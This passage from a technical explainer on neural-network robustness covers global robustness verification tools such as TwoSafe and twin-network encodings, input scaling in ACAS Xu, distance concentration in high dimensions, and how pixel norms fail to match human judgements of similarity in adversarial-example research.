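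On a single machine, the solver found a violation at point 1 within 5 seconds for the smallest tolerance, but needed more than ten hours to prove robustness for the largest. Proving robustness can take longer because the solver has to rule out violations in the whole neighbourhood rather than find one.

### Single runs and pairs of runs

Under the local definition, the advice at x₀ is known before the search begins, so one run of the network on a nearby x can show a violation. Under the global definition, showing a violation requires comparing two runs, because "strong left" and "strong right" may each be good advice for their own situations even when a sudden change from one to the other is a violation. Computer scientists call a requirement on single runs a safety property and a requirement on pairs of runs a 2-safety property.

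The two-copy encoding turns a pair of runs into one run of a larger network, so a verifier for single runs can check it. However, *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) points out that the annual verification competition's standard language for stating such problems cannot express properties of pairs of runs. This may be one reason most tools still concentrate on local robustness.

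The two-copy query quickly becomes impractical to solve exactly as networks grow. Wang, Huang and Zhu, in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, report that exact methods could not solve it within 24 hours for a network with 64 hidden units. They add variables for the difference between the two copies and compute an upper limit on the change in output instead of its exact maximum. This took under five hours for networks with more than 5,000 units. On networks small enough to compute the exact maximum, their limit was 13% to 40% above it.

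They also show how an analysis of a controller can determine the tolerance for a network's error. In a simulation, a car follows another and a network estimates the distance between them from camera images. The analysis showed that the car stays safe if the estimate is never wrong by more than 0.14 (in the simulation's units). If each pixel changes by at most 2/255 of its range, the estimate is certified to change by at most 0.0568. Adding the network's own largest error, 0.0730, gives 0.1298, which is within the limit. The pixel radius was still an assumption, and 0.0730 is only the largest error in a set of images, so the argument is weaker than a proof for every image.

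### Agreement only where the network is confident

A different way to let labels switch is to compare them only where the network is confident. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, measure confidence with softmax, a function that turns scores z₁, ..., zₙ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + ... + exp(zₙ))

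The largest of these numbers is the confidence, and its position gives the label. With N(x) as the label at x and κ as the threshold, they require

for every x and x′ with |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for each feature i, and conf(x) > κ: N(x) = N(x′)

They encode two copies of the network for an existing solver. Since the solver cannot handle softmax, they approximate it with 35 straight segments and comparisons between scores. The approximation is close for two labels, but its error can exceed 0.3 for five. When a later team tried it on larger networks, the method often reported violations that did not exist.

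That team (Athavale and colleagues, 2026) added the condition conf(x′) > κ, which gives the weaker version described earlier. They call it symmetric and the 2024 version asymmetric. Suppose a model has one feature, x, and gives one label the score x and the other the score 0. Its confidence exceeds 75% when x is above about 1.099 or below about −1.099. At a radius of 1.5, the asymmetric version fails, because 1.1 is a confident input and its neighbour −0.4 has the other label. The symmetric version holds, because confident inputs with different labels are at least about 2.2 apart.

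### How TwoSafe follows two inputs at once

Their 2026 tool, TwoSafe, replaces the search through ReLU states with sets of possible values. It works as follows.

1. It describes all pairs of nearby inputs together. For a feature between 0 and 1 and a radius of 0.1, one input is 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b and the other is 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c, where a, b and c each range from −1 to 1. Their difference is 0.05b − 0.05c. Each input can take any value from 0 to 1, but the two are never more than 0.1 apart.
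2. It passes three sets through the network layer by layer: the possible values in one run, those in the other, and the possible differences. Linear steps are exact. Where a ReLU could be active or inactive, the tool encloses its possible outputs in a slightly larger set.
3. At the output, it takes each pair of different labels and checks whether one run could confidently give one label while the other run confidently gives the other. A confidence above κ requires the winning score to lead every other by at least ln(κ/(1 − κ)), which is about 1.4 for 80% and 4.6 for 99%. If no pair of labels passes this test, the network is robust.
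4. If some pair does pass, the tool runs the network on the suspected inputs. If the violation is real, the search ends. Otherwise the enclosing sets were too large, and the tool halves the range of one of the variables from step 1 and tries again on both halves.

The tool needs a separate record of the differences because the other two sets don't record which inputs are paired. If each run can produce any output from 0 to 1, subtracting the two ranges gives a possible difference anywhere from −1 to 1, even if the two inputs were identical. The tool also does not simply cut the input space in two, because that would lose pairs with one input on each side of the cut.

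The table gives some results for the symmetric version. The activity network uses data from wearable sensors to recognise whether someone is walking, standing or doing something else.

| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | Radius | κ | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.6 | robust | 6,914 s |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.99 | robust | 146 s |
| Activity | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | robust | 11 s |
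| Activity | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.6 | not robust | 11 s |
| Activity | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.8 | none | over 2 h |
| Activity | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.9 | robust | 11 s |

Athavale and colleagues say the previous limit for this kind of property was 15 ReLUs. That limit applies only to confidence-based definitions, since Wang, Huang and Zhu had already handled networks with thousands of units by using a bound on the output instead. Size is also a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The activity network is larger than the ACAS Xu network, but its proofs took seconds, perhaps because its developers had trained it with a penalty on large weights, which tends to make verification easier.

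The proof for the activity network covers the full range of all 561 inputs, while the proof for ACAS Xu covers only a smaller region where the intruder is distant and slow and the aircraft itself is fast. "Global" robustness for ACAS Xu therefore applies to every pair of neighbours in that region, as in Katz and colleagues' definition, which is also limited to a region D. The proof gives no guarantee about close encounters.

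### Guarantees that may cover no input

A confidence-based guarantee is true but empty if no input in the region reaches the required confidence. There is then nothing to compare, so the network passes whatever advice it gives. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge this risk. While TwoSafe runs, it checks whether the centres of its sets reach the required confidence. It found such centres for every network except ACAS Xu, so the ACAS Xu proofs may not apply to any input.

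The scale of the scores may explain this. Alberti and colleagues show that converting a network's output to the units of the original table requires multiplying it by about 374 and adding a constant. If softmax is applied to the unconverted outputs, a confidence of 99% requires a lead of at least 4.6, or more than 1,700 in the table's units. In the same region, one of the original safety requirements limits the score for "clear of conflict" to 1,500, so leads of 1,700 may not occur there.

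Multiplying all scores by the same positive number never changes the advice, but it does change the confidence. With two labels, a lead of 0.01 gives a confidence of 50.2%. Converted to the table's units, the lead is 3.74 and the confidence is 97.7%. So the robustness verdict can depend on how the outputs are scaled, even when the decisions stay the same. This matters more for ACAS Xu, whose networks were trained to imitate a table of costs, than for classifiers trained to produce probabilities.

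In their 2024 experiments, Athavale and colleagues tested a credit-risk network at distances of up to 1.0 and proved it robust above a confidence of 75%, even at the larger distances. If every feature runs from 0 to 1, all inputs are within a distance of 1.0 of each other. A proof at that distance would mean that either no input reaches 75% confidence or every applicant gets the same label. A verifier could guard against such cases by reporting, for each label, at least one input that exceeds the threshold.

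### Splitting on the difference

In August 2026, Fukuda and colleagues returned to the definition that limits the change in a score, which needs no confidence threshold. They use a branch-and-bound method, which first tries to prove robustness for the whole problem with a fast approximate verifier. If the verifier reports a violation that is not real, the method splits the problem in two and tries again on each part.

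Earlier tools split on the state of a single ReLU in one run, whereas Fukuda and colleagues split on the sign of d, the difference between the numbers that a ReLU receives in the two runs. The difference between the ReLU's outputs always lies between 0 and d. If d can be anything from −1 to 1, the approximate verifier has to enclose the possible output differences between two straight lines. At d = 0, these lines allow an output difference of up to 0.5 in either direction, although the true difference is 0. Treating negative and positive values of d separately removes this error.

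They tried the method on 230 ACAS Xu problems with a radius of 0.1 and a limit of seven minutes each. The approximate verifier alone solved 42. Splitting on differences solved another 67, leaving 121 unsolved, while two variants that split on single ReLUs solved only 9 and 12 more than the verifier alone. The method is also incomplete, because the sign of d does not determine whether the ReLU is active in either run. On a set of small colour photographs, it solved 23 additional problems, fewer than the variants' 28 and 31.

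For the photographs, the region is a small box around one image, in which no pixel differs from the original by more than 12/256 of its range. The method compares all pairs of neighbours inside the box. A guarantee for the box is stronger than local robustness, but much weaker than a guarantee for all photographs.

### One radius for metres and degrees

Each of these tests on ACAS Xu applies one radius to all five inputs, although they are a distance, two angles and two speeds. This is possible because the networks receive scaled inputs. The scaling subtracts a mean from each input and then divides by a range, which is 60,261 feet for the distance, a full turn for each angle, 1,100 feet per second for the aircraft's own speed and 1,200 feet per second for the intruder's. The table converts three of the radii back to the original units, assuming that they apply to scaled inputs.

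| Input | Radius 0.001 (TwoSafe) | Radius 0.018 (Katz and colleagues) | Radius 0.1 (Fukuda and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 18 m | 331 m | 1,837 m |
| Each angle | 0.36° | 6.5° | 36° |
| Own speed | 0.3 m/s | 6.0 m/s | 34 m/s |
| Intruder's speed | 0.4 m/s | 6.6 m/s | 37 m/s |

At a radius of 0.018, an error of 331 metres therefore counts as much as an error of 6.5 degrees. The designers scaled the inputs so that the networks could learn from them. The scaling does not reflect how accurate the sensors are or which encounters a pilot would consider similar.

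The effect of these changes depends on how far away the intruder is. If it is 15 kilometres away, a 6.5-degree change in angle moves it sideways by about 1.7 kilometres, and a 331-metre change in distance hardly matters. If it is 300 metres away, the same change in angle moves it by only 34 metres, but the permitted change in distance could put it anywhere from the point of collision to more than 600 metres away. A network that gave the same advice throughout that neighbourhood would be robust but could be dangerous.

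The metric also treats some nearby inputs as far apart. An intruder almost directly behind the aircraft can be at 179 degrees to the left or 179 degrees to the right. These directions are 2 degrees apart, but their scaled values differ by 0.994. None of the global tests above would compare them, so the tests would miss a sudden change in advice between the two directions.

Alberti and colleagues address part of this problem. They describe an "embedding gap" between requirements that experts write in physical units and the scaled numbers that verifiers check. Their platform, CAISAR, builds the scaling into the network, so engineers can state requirements in physical units. This makes the assumptions visible but slows the proofs. One verifier proved six of the ten original ACAS Xu requirements on scaled inputs but ran out of time on four of those six when the scaling was included.

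Separate radii for each input would also help, and both the 2024 definition and TwoSafe allow them. An engineer whose sensors are accurate to 30 metres and 1 degree could use about 0.0016 for the distance and 0.0028 for the angles. These limits would still be the same for near and distant intruders. To limit how far the intruder moves in space, the neighbourhood would have to combine distance and direction. That condition is not linear in the network's inputs, so a solver like Reluplex could not handle it in that form.

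## Two spheres in 500 dimensions: what happens to distance when there are many features

The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, so an engineer can work out what a radius means for each of them. A colour photograph has three inputs per pixel, which makes 3,072 for an image of 32 by 32 pixels and 150,528 for one of 224 by 224. With this many features, random points are almost equally far apart, and norms that roughly agree in a plane can differ by a factor of several hundred.

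### Random points are almost equally far apart

Pick two random points in a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, so that every feature is an independent number between 0 and 1. For a single feature, the squared difference between the points has a mean of 1/6 and a variance of 7/180. The squared L2 distance adds up d such terms, so its mean is d/6 and its standard deviation is √(7d/180). Taking the square root roughly halves the relative spread, which gives, for large d:

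mean distance ≈ √(d/6)

standard deviation ≈ 0.24

standard deviation / mean ≈ 0.59/√d

The mean distance keeps growing with the number of features while the spread around it stays at about 0.24.

| Features | Mean distance | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.52 | 48% |
| 50 | 2.87 | 8.4% |
| 500 | 9.13 | 2.6% |
| 3,072 | 22.6 | 1.1% |
| 150,528 | 158 | 0.15% |

In a space with many dimensions, even the nearest of many points is far away. *Lower Bounds on Performance of Metric Tree Indexing Schemes* (2008) reports an experiment with 10,000 random points in a 50-dimensional cube. The median distance from a random query point to its nearest neighbour was 1.97, which is 69% of the average distance between two points. With 10,000 points in a square, the ratio would be about 1%.

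An analyst therefore cannot pick a radius by looking for a natural break between near and far points. In 3,072 dimensions, a ball of radius 21 around a random point contains almost no other random points, and a ball of radius 24 contains almost all of them.

Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved a general theorem about this effect, which had practical importance for databases that search for similar images. They take a fixed number of data points and a query point that does not depend on them, and let the number of dimensions m grow. Let D be the distance from the query to a random data point. If, for some positive constant p,

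Var(Dᵖ / E[Dᵖ]) → 0 as m → ∞

then for every η > 0

P(farthest distance ≤ (1 + η) × nearest distance) → 1

The proof uses the condition to show that each distance, divided by its typical size, approaches 1. Since the number of points is fixed, the largest and smallest of these ratios also approach 1, and so does the largest divided by the smallest.

Beyer and colleagues show that the condition holds for independent features with the same distribution, and also in a constructed case where all features are correlated and each new one varies more than the last. It fails if every feature is a copy of the same number, because the points then lie on a line. In simulations with a million random points, the farthest point was about ten million times as far away as the nearest in one dimension, but only four times as far in 20 dimensions. When they placed the points on a two-dimensional plane inside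 the larger space, the ratio stayed roughly at its two-dimensional value, however many coordinates they added.

The usual reply to the theorem is that real data resemble the plane more than the cube. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, so photographs occupy only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is the number of variables needed to describe it. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimates it from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. In a k-dimensional set, doubling the radius around a point multiplies the number of neighbours by about 2ᵏ, so k can be estimated from how quickly that number grows with the radius. For ImageNet, with 150,528 values per image, the estimates range from 26 to 43 dimensions. If distances between these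 photographs behaved like distances in a cube of that dimension, their relative spread would be 9% to 12% instead of 0.15%.

These estimates are uncertain. Pope and colleagues put MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, at 7 to 13 dimensions, while *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) gets about 97 with a different method. Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues warn that existing estimators can fail significantly when the data violate their assumptions (*A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality*, 2026). Pope and colleagues' method also starts from L2 distances between images, so it presupposes a metric.

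Distances can still be useful when their relative spread is small. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) argues that their usefulness depends on whether they are informative about the truth behind noisy data, which concentration alone does not determine. Suppose two classes differ by 0.1 in the mean of each of 3,072 features, and every feature also has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. Two members of the same class are then typically 23.5 apart, and members of different classes 24.2. This difference is below 3%, but it is more than twice the random variation in the distances, which is about 0.3. A distance can therefore help to tell the classes apart even though no radius separates them cleanly.

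### The growing gap between norms

Researchers who test image classifiers often let every colour value change by up to 8/255 of its range, or about 3%. We can compare changing all 150,528 values of a photograph in this way with changing a single value from 0 to 1.

| Norm | Every value changes by 8/255 | One value changes by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.031 | 1 |
| L2 | 12.2 | 1 |
| L1 | 4,722 | 1 |
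| L0 | 150,528 | 1 |

Under L∞, the change to a single value is 32 times the larger of the two. Under L2, it is 12 times the smaller. For any change v to n features,

‖v‖∞ ≤ ‖v‖₂ ≤ √n × ‖v‖∞

and v reaches the upper limit when all features change by the same amount. With two features, L2 and L∞ can differ by a factor of 1.41 at most. With the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit the factor can reach 28, and with 150,528 values it can reach 388.

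Converting between radii cannot close this gap. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) multiply an L∞ radius by √(n/π) to get an L2 neighbourhood of roughly the same volume. For MNIST, an L∞ radius of 0.3 becomes an L2 radius of 4.74. The L2 neighbourhood then includes images in which 22 pixels have switched from black to white, although the L∞ neighbourhood excludes even one such switch. The L∞ neighbourhood also includes images in which all 784 pixels have changed by 0.3, which is an L2 distance of 8.4 and well outside the L2 neighbourhood.

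Volume can be a misleading way to compare neighbourhoods in high dimensions. The L2 and L∞ neighbourhoods would have equal volumes if the L2 radius were about 4.09. The rule gives a radius only 16% larger, but volume grows with the 784th power of the radius, so the L2 neighbourhood has about 10⁵⁰ times the volume of the L∞ one.

### When the norm reverses a ranking

For a linear classifier, the effect of the norm on robustness follows from a short calculation. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and chooses its label by the sign of the score:

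s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ... + wₙxₙ + b

Suppose that s is positive, that the features have no upper or lower limits, and that an attacker may make a change of size r. How far the attacker can lower the score depends on the norm:

- Under L∞, every feature may move by r. Moving each one against the sign of its weight lowers the score by r × (|w₁| + ... + |wₙ|).
- Under L2, the best change points directly against the list of weights and lowers the score by r × √(w₁² + ... + wₙ²).
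- Under L1, the best change spends all of r on the feature with the largest weight and lowers the score by r × max|wᵢ|.

The input reaches the boundary when this reduction equals s. The distance to the boundary is therefore

L∞: |s| / ‖w‖₁

L2: |s| / ‖w‖₂

L1: |s| / ‖w‖∞

For the toy classifier at (0.50, 0.30), s is 0.10 and both weights are 1, so the distance is 0.05 under L∞, 0.071 under L2 and 0.10 under L1. Only the L∞ distance is below the earlier radius of 0.06.

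Suppose two classifiers each take 100 features as input. One puts a weight of 1 on a single feature, ignores the rest and gives some input a score of 1. The other puts a weight of 0.1 on every feature and gives the same input a score of 2.

| Norm | Distance to boundary, one-feature model | Distance to boundary, 100-feature model |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 1 | 0.2 |
| L2 | 1 | 2 |
| L1 | 1 | 20 |

The 100-feature model is twice as robust as the other model under L2 and one fifth as robust under L∞. Changing the radius cannot make the two results agree, because each distance is already the largest radius at which the label stays the same.

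Each norm suits a different kind of fault. If the features are sensor readings and a calibration error shifts all of them by 0.3, the score of the 100-feature model can fall by 3, which flips its label, while the one-feature model keeps its label. If a single sensor jumps by 1.5, the one-feature model may fail, but the score of the 100-feature model falls by at most 0.15. Under independent noise in every sensor, the models rank in the same order as under the L2 norm. With a standard deviation of 0.5 per sensor, the one-feature model flips in about 2.3% of cases and the 100-feature model in about 0.003%. To choose a norm, an engineer has to know which faults the sensors are prone to, and the models' weights don't contain that information.

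The reversal occurs with only a few features. If the second model has n features with a weight of 1/√n each and still gives a score of 2, its L2 distance stays at 2, but its L∞ distance is 2/√n, which is below 1 once there are five features. With 150,528 features, it is about 0.005.

### Errors close to almost every point

High dimensions also affect where a model's errors can lie. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), first titled *Adversarial Spheres*, studies this with an artificial dataset. Each input is a list of 500 numbers. Half of the inputs have a Euclidean length of 1 and form one class, and the other half have a length of 1.3 and form the other. The classes are therefore two spheres with a common centre, and the correct label of every point on them is certain.

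A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones, 10 million from each sphere. At 95% confidence, its error rate on the inner sphere is at most about 3 in 10 million.

They then searched for errors by starting at a random point on the inner sphere, taking small steps that made the network's answer worse, and rescaling the point to length 1 after each step. Any misclassified point they found therefore belonged to the inner class. The average L2 distance from a starting point to the nearest error found was 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart. In 100 dimensions the average distance to an error was about 0.7, and in lower dimensions the search found no errors, though some may exist.

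Under the plain definition of local robustness, even a perfect classifier for this dataset has a radius smaller than 0.18. It checks whether the length of the input exceeds 1.15, so a move of 0.15 straight outwards changes its label. But that move leaves the sphere and reaches points that belong to neither class. The network's errors are a defect because they lie on the sphere itself, where the perfect classifier makes none.

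Gilmer and colleagues also proved that such nearby errors are unavoidable for any model that makes errors at all on this dataset. Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that a model misclassifies, up to one half, and let d(E) be the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error. In n dimensions, d(E) is at most of the order of

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

Here Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability μ. It is 2.33 when μ is 1%.

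The proof relies on an older geometric result that, among all regions of a given area on a sphere, a round cap is on average the farthest from the other points. In three dimensions, a cap with 1% of the area begins at a height of 0.98, close to the pole. In 500 dimensions, each coordinate of a random point is approximately normal with a standard deviation of 1/√500, or 0.045, so a cap with 1% of the area begins at a height of about 2.33 × 0.045 = 0.10, just above the equator. Nearly all points lie close to the equator, so nearly all are a short distance from the cap.

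| Error rate on the inner sphere | Greatest average distance to an error (500 dimensions, approximate) |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.14 |
| 1 in a million | 0.21 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.27 |

Reducing the error rate from one in a million to one in a billion moves errors only 0.06 farther away. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and when errors were frequent enough to count, the measured distances were close to the theoretical limit. On this dataset, better robustness on the sphere therefore requires fewer errors.

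The limit does not apply to a model with no errors, and one of the designs tested achieved this. It multiplies the squares of 500 rotated coordinates by learned coefficients, adds the results, and assigns a point to the inner sphere if the sum is below 1. The model makes no errors anywhere on the spheres if all the coefficients lie between 0.59 and 1. They all did after training on 50 million points. After training on one million, more than 300 were outside this range, although the model still made no errors on 20 million test points.

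Averaging explains why a classifier with many wrong coefficients can make so few errors. Suppose that 250 coefficients are 1.1 and the other 250 are 0.5, all of them wrong. A random point on the inner sphere has its squared length spread almost evenly over the coordinates, so the weighted sum is about 0.8, with a standard deviation of about 0.02. Fewer than one point in a billion billion reaches a sum of 1 and is misclassified. An attacker, however, can shift the squared length towards the coordinates with the coefficient 1.1. The sum reaches 1 when those coordinates hold five sixths of the squared length, which requires moving a typical point a distance of about 0.36.

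### From spheres to photographs

The geometric effect behind the theorem is called concentration of measure: in many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any region that fills at least half of the space. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, applied it to the cube, where images with pixel values between 0 and 1 lie. They consider a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. Let U be the highest density of that class, relative to an even spread over the whole cube. A random member of the class is either misclassified already or within an L2 distance ε of a point with another label, with a probability of at least

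1 − U × exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) gives this form, which corrects a misprint in the original. If a class fills a tenth of the cube evenly, U is 10, and the probability at ε = 1 is at least 93%, regardless of the number of features. In 3,072 dimensions, a distance of 1 is less than a twentieth of the typical distance between random points.

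The same formula holds for L∞ but is nearly useless there. A pixel's full range is 1, so the radii of interest are much smaller, and at 8/255 the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. No strong guarantee is possible, because a classifier can split the cube halfway along one feature, and only about 6% of the cube then lies within 8/255 of the split. Shafahi and colleagues call the question in their title "ill-posed", partly because the limits on robustness depend on the metric.

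The limits also depend on U, which can grow as fast as the exponential term shrinks. Shafahi and colleagues show this with MNIST digits enlarged by replacing each pixel with a block of b × b identical pixels. This multiplies the number of features by b², but the best achievable L2 radius and the L2 size of the image both grow by a factor of b. Adding features therefore makes no fundamental difference when they only duplicate existing ones. Classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each, were far easier to attack than classifiers for digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels, which Shafahi and colleagues attribute to the greater variety of the photographs.

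In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) asked what data must look like for a robust classifier to exist. They prove that at least one class must have most of its probability in a region whose volume is at most a constant times exp(−nε), where ε is the L2 radius. This condition is not sufficient, since several classes could be concentrated in the same small region. If the regions are also far enough apart, a robust classifier exists. The two spheres meet both conditions for radii below 0.15, because a sphere's surface has no volume and the gap between the two is 0.3.

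Measurements on real images suggest that geometry accounts for only part of the vulnerability of trained networks. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a region that contains 1% of the MNIST digits and is as far as possible from the others, and found one at an average L2 distance of 6.59. For an ordinary network that misclassified 0.7% of the digits, the average distance from a digit to the nearest error was only 1.3, so the errors were much closer than they had to be.

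Mahloujifar and colleagues made a similar comparison for L∞. They found a region that contains 14% of the CIFAR-10 images, with 29% of the images either inside it or within 8/255 of it. A classifier that made its errors exactly in that region would fail on 29% of the images under attack. A leading robustly trained network with a comparable error rate of 13% failed on 53% under attack. For MNIST at a radius of 0.3, the failure rates under attack were much closer, at 8% and 11%. Classifiers with errors in exactly these regions are hypothetical, and there may be no learning algorithm that can produce them. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) adds that the method ignores the images' labels and so does not give a realistic limit.

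Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the effect of dimension more directly by shrinking the same photographs to several resolutions and training separate networks for each. They first estimated how much of the cube each class occupies, and found that the estimated volume shrank at least exponentially as the resolution grew. With volumes this small, Shafahi and colleagues' formula gives a negative value for realistic perturbations, so their theorem gives no reason to expect that larger images are easier to attack.

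In experiments by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, networks were easier to attack when the images were larger, at least by their measure. This was the mean squared change per colour value that was enough to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust networks, it fell by a factor of about 6 to more than 20, depending on the dataset, when image size increased from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. The researchers leave open whether the data or the design of the networks is the cause.

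The same results look different in L2. The L2 size of a change is the root-mean-square change per value multiplied by the square root of the number of values, and the number of values rose 39-fold. In the dataset of food photographs, the L2 distance an attacker needed grew from about 2.0 to 5.2, and it also grew in the other two datasets. The per-value measure is arguably fairer here, because enlarging a picture together with its perturbation increases the L2 distance without making the perturbation more noticeable. But an analyst who used the same L2 radius at every resolution would conclude that the networks for larger images were more robust.

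## A photograph: pixel distance and what people see as similar

People can judge directly whether two pictures show the same thing, so pictures allow a check on the norms. The two often disagree.

A white stroke 20 pixels high and 2 pixels wide forms a digit 1 on a black grid of 28 by 28 pixels. Moving the stroke one pixel to the right turns 20 pixels off and 20 others on. Adding a horizontal bar of 8 pixels to the left of its top row turns the 1 into a 7.

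| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke moves one pixel | 40 | 40 | 6.3 | 1 |
| Bar turns the 1 into a 7 | 8 | 8 | 2.8 | 1 |

Under L0, L1 and L2, the shifted 1 is farther from the original than the 7 is. Under L∞, they are equally far. Any neighbourhood large enough to include the shifted 1 therefore includes the 7. Slight rotations cause the same problem. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) describes norms as neither necessary nor sufficient for capturing perceptual similarity, since pictures that look alike can be far apart in pixel distance, and pictures that are close in pixel distance can show different things.

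Two changes to a photograph can be the same size in pixel distance but look very different to people. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with an L2 size of 19. Random noise of the same size, spread over the whole picture, was imperceptible.

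Researchers now often report a second distance alongside the norm. A common choice is LPIPS, which compares the internal features a neural network computes for two images and is fitted to human judgements. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), an attack with an L∞ radius of 8/255 changed images by an average LPIPS of 0.067. Cropping an image by two pixels and resizing it changed it by a similar amount, 0.074, even though this can alter a pixel at a sharp edge by far more than 8/255. *RAID* (2025), a set of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, has a mean LPIPS of 0.09 at the same radius, with a standard deviation of 0.07, so the same radius produced quite different amounts of distortion. L1 has a similar problem. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026), limiting the largest single change in an L1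 attack to 4/255 cut the median LPIPS by 68%, while the attack's success rate fell only from 89% to 86%.

### Digits whose correct label changes inside the ball

Tramèr and colleagues asked what this means for models that researchers had made robust. Standard robustness tests look for small changes that alter the model's label, on the assumption that the correct label stays the same. Tramèr and colleagues looked for the opposite error. Let O(x) be the label that people would give to x. An input x* within ε of a correctly classified x is an invariance error if

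f(x*) = f(x), but O(x*) ≠ O(x)

and people still recognise x* as a member of some class.

For each of 100 MNIST digits, a program searched the training set for the digit of another class that came closest after small shifts and rotations, then made the original more like that digit. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. An altered digit counted as a success if at least 70% of the people who saw it agreed on a new label.

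| Permitted change | Success, by program | Success, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| L0 (26 pixels on average) | 55% | – |
| L∞, radius 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L∞, radius 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

No unaltered digit changed its label by this standard. The high figure for hand-edited digits suggests that the program missed many possible changes.

Within a radius of 0.4, a black pixel (0) can become grey (0.4) and a white one (1) can fade to 0.6, which is enough to draw a visible new stroke and weaken an old one. A classifier that first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 undoes any such change to a purely black-and-white digit, so it returns the old label even if people now see a different digit.

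The next table shows how often three models agreed with people on the successfully altered digits.

| Model | L0 | L∞, 0.3 | L∞, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Trained against L∞ attacks of radius 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Trained against L2 attacks of radius 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |

The L∞ percentages are based on at most a few dozen digit images, and only the 0% figure comes from testing a robust model inside the neighbourhood it was meant for. But all the robust models in the study agreed with people less often than the ordinary one did. When Tramèr and colleagues trained models against larger and larger perturbations, the models agreed with people less and less.

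They also tested a certified model, proven to keep the correct test label for 87% of MNIST digits under any L∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits their program made for that radius, the model returned the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time (60% according to the paper's introduction). On the hand-edited digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the label stays the same. The 87% figure is based on the assumption that this label is also right throughout the neighbourhood.

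### Why robustness in the whole ball forces errors

If the correct label changes inside a neighbourhood, a model that gives the whole neighbourhood one label must be wrong somewhere in it, as in the one-feature example. Fixing this requires a smaller radius or a different metric.

In the example of the digit 1, reducing the L2 radius below 2.8 excludes the 7, but it also excludes the shifted 1, so a model can pass the test and still fail when the stroke moves by a pixel. Tramèr and colleagues call a metric aligned with human labels if every input is closer to all members of its own class than to any member of another class. They prove that constructing an aligned metric is as hard as solving the classification task. With such a metric, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify every input, since the nearest example would always have the correct label. Conversely, a perfect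 classifier yields an aligned metric if we set the distance to 0 between inputs with the same label and 1 between inputs with different labels.

That is more than most engineers need. A guarantee is correct as long as its radius is small enough that no correct label changes inside it. It then leaves out some harmless changes, which an engineer can test separately. However, on MNIST, even models trained at L∞ radii below 0.1 made more invariance errors on the altered digits than the ordinary model did.

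Accuracy on the usual test set does not reveal these errors, because MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white. Tramèr and colleagues give the example that the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 helps to predict an 8 in MNIST, even after L∞ changes of 0.4, but has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. When they also rotated and shifted the training digits, the models agreed with people more often, though still less often than the ordinary model did.

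### The standard ball for photographs

Radii of 0.3 and 0.4 are about ten times the usual radius for colour photographs, 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues found invalid images even at 8/255 (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, 2024). They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier that kept the correct label on 73.7% of 10,000 test images under a standard set of attacks. Three people and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the classifier.

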